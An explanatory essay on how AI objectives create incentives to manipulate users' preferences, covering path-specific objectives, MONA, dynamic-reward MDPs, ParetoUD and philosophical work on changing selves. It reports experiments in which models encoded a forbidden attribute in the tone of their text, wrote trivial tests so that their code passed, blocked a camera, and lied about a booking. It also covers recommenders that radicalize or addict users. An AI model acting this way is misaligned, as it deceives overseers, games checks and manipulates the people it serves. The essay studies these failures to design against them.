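Suppose recommending a long series gets someone into the habit of opening the app every evening. The habit leads to more clicks, which the objective counts, but it also changes the person's taste, which the objective ignores. To score the recommendation, the designer has to know how this person would behave with the new habit and the taste they would have had without it, which no experiment can show because the same person can't both form the habit and not form it.

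Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They reply that a simulator can compute the answer, and that extra assumptions could narrow it down in some cases. They also argue that an inaccurate forecast of taste still removes the incentive, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the action the system is scoring. This is the proposal's best feature, because a forecasting error makes the recommendations worse without giving the system an incentive to manipulate anyone. But the simulator still needs a model of how real people's tastes change, which raises the same difficulties that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues met when they tried to estimate one.

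The designer also needs to choose the default action carefully. The choice makes no difference in the two-step example, because making B the default would add 1 point to both scores. But if the default for the ice-cream agent were to barge, the agent would plan as if the person would be in the river at the next step whatever it did. Waiting and barging would then both score 10, so the objective would not favour waiting. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy that the designer trusts. Where nobody can simulate such a policy, they suggest using a rule for how the state usually develops, or holding the state fixed.

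The designer also has to decide which parts of a person's mind are delicate. If the designer includes taste but forgets mood, the system can still gain by making people angry. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide the real world into the parts of a diagram, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that choosing what to protect is a complicated ethical decision. They call early work by Carroll and colleagues on modelling users' preferences promising, but that work helps mainly with observing preferences.

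Unintended drift is the most serious objection. Farquhar and colleagues concede that stability seems hard to prove. One bad example can show that a state is unstable. But anything that can be manipulated is by definition unstable under some kinds of behaviour, so stability can only be a matter of degree. In one of their own examples, the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them. A path-specific recommender would show that content for the same reason that it would choose item B at 1.2 points.

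*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* therefore defines influence incentives more broadly. An objective creates one whenever every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system, even as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues answer that their agents could help researchers study such side effects, which is reasonable but doesn't protect users in the meantime.

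### From recommenders to language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied a path-specific objective to a language model or a real recommender. The closest method is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which removes a language model's incentive to pursue reward from later steps. It trains the model on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, without using what actually happens afterwards.

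In one of their experiments, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, then used the difference to make its decision. With MONA, it stopped doing this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality.

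MONA cuts every path through later steps, whereas the path-specific objective cuts only those through the delicate state. But MONA leaves in place the path through whoever approves the current step, which matters most for a chatbot trained on ratings. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model still has an incentive to influence that approver, and that MONA can't prevent sycophancy.

In another of their experiments, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result that a frozen copy of the model achieved when it finished the task. The model then learned to slant its summaries in ways that influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. A baseline such as the forecast in a path-specific objective would fail similarly if the system's actions could affect it.

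Much of a chatbot's value comes from changing what people believe, and a path-specific objective would have to account for this. In the example of the chatbot that falsely reported a successful booking, suppose the default is an honest reply. The objective would score the lie by the rating of a user who read it but still believed that the booking had failed, so the lie would gain nothing. But if a user asked for the capital of Australia and the default were to say nothing, the objective would score a correct answer as if the user had learned nothing from it. The designer would have to decide which beliefs a reply may change, probably for each kind of question.

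*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already suggested using the solutions to reward tampering for language models that could tamper with human feedback. It also raised the simpler possibility of having someone other than the user evaluate the model's behaviour. The model would then gain nothing from what the user believed, but it could still gain by misleading the evaluator.

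## Which preferences to satisfy when preferences can be changed

An outside evaluator still has to judge a system by somebody's preferences, and even one user's preferences can conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, begins with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food, so whatever the assistant does now goes against one of her requests.

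The question gets harder if the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but when she gave the first instruction, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

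### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has states s and actions a like an ordinary MDP, but also a set of mental states θ, each with its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The system's action can affect both the world and the person's mind:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the chance of arriving in state s′ and mental state θ′

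Here θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current techniques for learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

Each reward function can score every action, including actions taken while the person is in another mental state. People make such judgments all the time. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what their friends should let them do when drunk.

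In a DR-MDP, the optimal policy can depend on which of the person's mental states is used to evaluate it. If one policy is optimal under every mental state the person could reach, choosing it is uncontroversial. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and "optimal" is undefined until someone decides which mental states to use for the evaluation.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original self. The two Bobs score each step like this:

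| | Original Bob | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| System shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| System does nothing | 10 | −100 |

An obvious objective is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this real-time reward:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summing over the steps t

If the system starts showing conspiracy theories, the original Bob scores the first step at −100. After that, a converted Bob gives every further step 100. The totals depend on the horizon:

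| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 2,800 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the best plan for any horizon above two steps is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The original Bob would have scored thirty steps of conspiracy theories at −3,000, but his preferences determine the reward only for the first step.

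Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, a defender of real-time reward has to assume that the two Bobs' scores share a common scale to conclude that Bob is better off. One could try to protect the original Bob by letting his disapproval grow with the length of the plan, but the converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and each could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's forever.

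Real-time reward is harder to defend in another of their examples. Suppose a person scores inaction at 5 and a certain influence at 0, and the influence makes them score everything 20 points higher. Inaction then gets 25 and the influence 20, so the person prefers inaction both before and after the change. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50 points, while influencing the person for nine steps and then doing nothing totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward therefore favours a plan that the person opposes throughout, because the influence raises all their scores.

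A better formula would not be enough to fix the conspiracy example, as another example in the paper shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are exactly Bob's numbers, so any formula that uses only the numbers must favor either converting Bob or leaving Diana on the couch, and many people would want neither.

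### Serving the first self

A system could instead judge every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

U = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Under this objective, the best policy is to leave Bob alone if he starts as his original self, and to keep showing him conspiracy theories if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up. If he somehow returned to his original self, the system would convert him again, even though he would now object. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he may repeat his earlier answer.

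Lock-in can also prevent people from trying things. In a variant of the cooking game Overcooked, a robot works with a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. Players come to enjoy whatever they do, and this player would sometimes put an onion in a pot because it helps the score. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to block access to the onions, in case the player comes to enjoy adding them. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has a reason to block access to the plates instead, because each soup takes three onions and a player who likes adding them has more to enjoy.

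A system that serves someone's first preferences can still have a reason to change them. In the example of Derek, the unhappy poet, a system that serves ambitious Derek's preferences turns him into someone who hates being a poet. The later Derek scores each step of his life at −10, and one can change the numbers to make his misery arbitrarily large without changing the system's plan.

The same thing happens to Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than his target. The system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Judged by his original preferences, this result gets a perfect score of 0, up from −1, but the anxious Charlie gives it −5.

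### Compared with doing nothing

As their baseline for influence, Carroll, Foote and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system never does anything. The "natural reward evolution" is the probability distribution over the sequences of mental states that would follow. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, ... | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, ... | π_noop)

and an objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for every optimal policy.

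They prove that real-time reward creates such an incentive under fairly weak conditions if the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers a person with two possible mental states, in a world without chance. A particular action moves the person permanently from θ₀ to θ₁. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. The incentive exists at a sufficiently long horizon if some policy π satisfies

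r̄(π, starting just after the change) > max r̄(π′, starting from θ₀), over policies π′ that never make the change

The converted person has to yield more reward per step than the system could get from the original one. The size of the reward lost in converting them doesn't matter, because the system loses it once and gains at every later step. If conversion loses 1,000 points and then brings in 1 extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

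The theorem applies to changes that last, such as an acquired taste, so it doesn't strictly cover Bob, whose conversion wears off when the system stops. The condition seems easy to meet. If a platform's users could acquire hundreds of different tastes, it would be surprising if none of them yielded more reward than the one they have.

### What a longer horizon adds and removes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that lengthening the horizon can either encourage or discourage influence, although the theorem makes short horizons look safer. A longer horizon allows the system to learn kinds of influence that take many steps. It also gives the gains from influence time to make up for the initial loss, as in Bob's case from the third step on. But it brings later losses into the calculation too, and these can outweigh the gains.

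Clickbait illustrates the last effect. Suppose a trusting reader gives an honest article 5 points and clickbait 6 (invented numbers), but clickbait leaves them disillusioned. A disillusioned reader gives clickbait 0 and an honest article only 2, but the honest article restores their trust. A myopic system picks whatever scores highest now, so it alternates between clickbait and honest articles and averages 4 points a step. A system that plans two steps ahead serves the honest article first, because an honest article followed by clickbait earns 11 points and the reverse order earns 8. It makes a new plan at every step, so it keeps putting off the clickbait and earns 5 points a step. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

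A horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn to build addictive habits, which a one-step system could not plan. The danger also does not always grow steadily with the horizon. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 point each step. Influence is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

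### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

MONA, the training method from the loan experiment, trains a system using only each step's immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has a control incentive over the present state, reward and approval, but over nothing that comes later. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the incentive extends to every later state and reward.

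In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and its code passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model got the same feedback and earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

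In a simpler experiment, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. It earned a point for each block it pushed in, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in two blocks, but with MONA it pushed in one. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon at which it didn't obstruct the camera.

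The drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognize as good. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top Go players until after the game, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They had in mind future systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

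When MONA is applied to a system that influences its users, much depends on who gives the approval. An editor who expects readers to resent clickbait can reject it. If Bob gives the approval, he rejects the conspiracy theories before he believes them but approves them once he does. MONA removes the system's incentive to convert Bob for the sake of later approval, but it doesn't settle whether the approval should come from Bob before or after his beliefs change.

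### Eight possible objectives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight answers to that question:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Incentive that remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | Move them to a mental state that pays more | The objections of earlier selves |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Produce a final self who approves | The views of every earlier self |
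| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keep them as they are, or change them to fulfil their first wishes | Freedom to change their mind, and possibly their later happiness |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves they would have become without the system | Change them to please selves who may never exist | Any improvement on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | None | Useful influence, and often any action at all |
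| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait | Planning ahead |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer selects | Change the real person to satisfy that self | Neutrality about which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could reach | Influence that no self ranks below inaction | Often everything except inaction |

Existing methods match several of these eight objectives, but only roughly, because real training data mix feedback from many people in many states of mind. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a long session uses something like real-time reward. Ordinary training on people's ratings of finished replies resembles final reward, which helps explain why such training produces flattery. Final reward is the most permissive of the eight. Even with a horizon of one step, it favours converting Bob, because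 the converted Bob looks back and awards 100 points while the original Bob would have awarded 10. The natural-shifts objective resembles both the safe-shift penalty for recommenders and the path-specific objective.

Privileged reward has problems even if the designer tries to pick a wise self. Some philosophers have suggested judging by an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed in 2004 to use what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can put a user into that state and ask what they would want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that even a well-chosen self can be a bad guide to influence. For example, if the designer privileges ambitious Derek, the system still makes him miserable.

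The comparison rests on a handful of toy examples with hand-picked numbers. They show that an objective can fail, which is all Carroll, Foote and colleagues claim for them, but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers label each outcome desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and acknowledge that these labels are partly a matter of taste. Their model also assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes. They argue that this strengthens their case, because the disagreement between selves remains even with perfect knowledge. That seems right, since a designer who knew everything about Bob and Diana would still have to decide which of each person's selves to satisfy.

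### Influence that every self accepts

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is their attempt to allow good influence without deciding which self is right. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every mental state θ that the person could reach

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of the policy as scored by θ. Inaction always passes this test. Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. The name combines the two conditions.

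The objective works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the objective allows the system to argue for either career. It compares how each self rates a career only with how that same self rates inaction, so there is no need to weigh the cook's happiness against the teacher's.

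Bob's original self vetoes the conspiracy theories because he scores them at −100 and inaction at 10. The converted Bob would score inaction at −100, but he can't veto it, since inaction is what other policies are compared against. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the trainer has to leave her alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues admit that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes, and suggest that this could be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

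The vetoes belong to every self the person could become under any policy, including policies the system would never use. A tutor that could make a pupil despise mathematics would need the approval of the pupil who despises mathematics before it could teach any. So the more ways a system has of changing people, the less it is allowed to do. That may be appropriate caution for a system nobody trusts, but it would be a strange rule for a teacher.

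But the test can permit influence that many people would object to. In Charlie's case, it allows a plan that makes him anxious so that he drinks more water. All the possible Charlies want him to drink more than one unit, and each scores the plan using his own level of anxiety, so the added anxiety never counts against the plan. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this outcome "hard to assess".

ParetoUD also needs a clear definition of inaction, as do the natural-shifts and constrained objectives. Inaction is harder to define for a video app, which has to show something, than for a tutor, which can stay silent. In the clickbait example, inaction means serving ordinary news, a choice the paper acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. Using a feed of random videos instead has the drawbacks discussed earlier. Kanwal and Tran's baseline, which varies with the setting, is more realistic but requires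 the designer to make another judgement.

Inaction may also be harmful. The X experiment suggests that people may keep following accounts an algorithm led them to, even after they switch it off. If a system has already influenced someone, comparing its next step with doing nothing treats all its earlier influence as natural. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that the concept is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be more cautious where they can't say what inaction would be. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't define a baseline that ParetoUD could compute.

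### Deciding on behalf of a later self

Derek Parfit discussed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the source of the poet example. Parfit doubted that people could, in practice, care about their lives as a whole without favouring any moment, because they always evaluate their lives at some particular time. Parfit also describes a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to act on the aims one has now. This is roughly equivalent to using initial reward in a system that updates to the person's current preferences at every step. Such a system would still encourage Derek to become a poet, but it would stop once he hated being one.

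According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the kind of experience L. A. Paul calls transformative can change people's core preferences and teach them what having the experience is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise. If poetry is like that, ambitious Derek doesn't fully know what he is asking for. An AI system with data on thousands of former poets might predict his unhappiness better than he can, but the prediction wouldn't settle whether the system should obey him.

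*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) examines a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Roughly, a nudge is legitimate under this test if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence and free from errors of reasoning. Requiring full evidence and sound reasoning would probably resolve Bob's case, since a conspiracy theorist who had both might well stop being one.

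The test works less well for changes in what people value. Pettigrew imagines a government nudging someone to adopt a child although they would rather remain child-free. Once the child arrives, the new parent loves it and is glad to have been nudged. No false belief is involved, and more evidence wouldn't change the parent's mind. But the government has steered someone toward a life they didn't want, knowing that they would come to want it. Paul and Sunstein raised this objection themselves.

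A natural fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as generalizing this idea to plans with many steps and many selves. Pettigrew argues that the simple fix still fails, and prefers to combine the selves' values into a single judgement. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew writes that a person facing such a decision should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values.

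With Bob's numbers, one can see how much then depends on the weights. If the converted Bob's scores get a weight of w and the original Bob's get 1 − w, showing conspiracy theories wins whenever

100w − 100(1 − w) > −100w + 10(1 − w)

which means whenever w is above about 35 percent. The threshold is the same for Diana. But nothing forces a designer to use the same weights in both cases. One could give the energized Diana 60 percent and the converted Bob 5 percent, and get the answer that seems right each time. Weighting therefore avoids the trap that catches formulas based on the scores alone. It also assumes a common scale for the selves, which ParetoUD was designed to avoid, and someone has to defend the 60 and the 5.

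Sometimes a person's later approval may not help to choose between options. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that for some life-changing decisions, people might be happy with their choice either way. Taylor, for example, could be equally glad to have become a cook or a teacher. They think a measure of welfare could possibly break the tie, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives are comparable. A tie like this is a reason for an AI system to be cautious, because whichever career it recommended, Taylor's later gratitude would not show that the advice was good.

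### Judging how the change happened

In the examples so far, people can approve or disapprove of the system's actions, but they can't separately say how they want to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model. Alice's first instruction was such a statement, because she expected to want fast food and asked the assistant not to give in. Treating her second request as just another change in taste ignores that she had predicted it.

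Giving Alice's first request absolute priority would be another form of lock-in, because people sometimes have good reasons to abandon a diet. The assistant could have asked her at the start how she might cancel the rule, for example by repeating the request the next morning. This doesn't require anyone to decide whether her earlier or later preference matters more. But it only works if she has thought about the matter in advance, and very few people have planned how their tastes should develop when they open a video app.

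In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann examines how people's values change and argues that AI systems must neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. Reward lock-in breaks this rule by preventing legitimate change, even when the locked-in preferences are the person's own.

Ammann suggests, as a first attempt at a criterion, asking how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who suspects that jazz has something to offer and goes to concerts until they love it has changed legitimately, unlike someone who learns to love it in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Both end up loving jazz, so the difference can't lie in the value of loving it. Ammann regards a third listener, who picks up the taste from a recommender, as a mixed case. Nobody forced them, but they didn't set out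 to change, and the feed may have made it harder to stop watching.

This criterion can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which the scores couldn't do. If Diana installed the trainer to get herself off the couch and can switch it off, the nudges are part of a change she is directing. But if Bob opened the app for football highlights, the conspiracy theories it shows him aren't part of any change he is directing. If these details were swapped, the verdicts should change too. A trainer that Diana's employer installed without asking her would be much harder to defend, however good she felt after the workout.

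A DR-MDP can accommodate such a rule, because its objective may depend on the whole history of actions and mental states, including whether the person asked for the change or tried to stop it. A designer would still have to decide what counts as trying to stop it. Closing the app is an obvious candidate, but people may never do that if the system has made them want to keep watching. It would be safer to ask users, before the system has influenced them much, how they want to change, and to check later changes against their answers. The system would then miss some changes that people would have welcomed but never thought to ask for.
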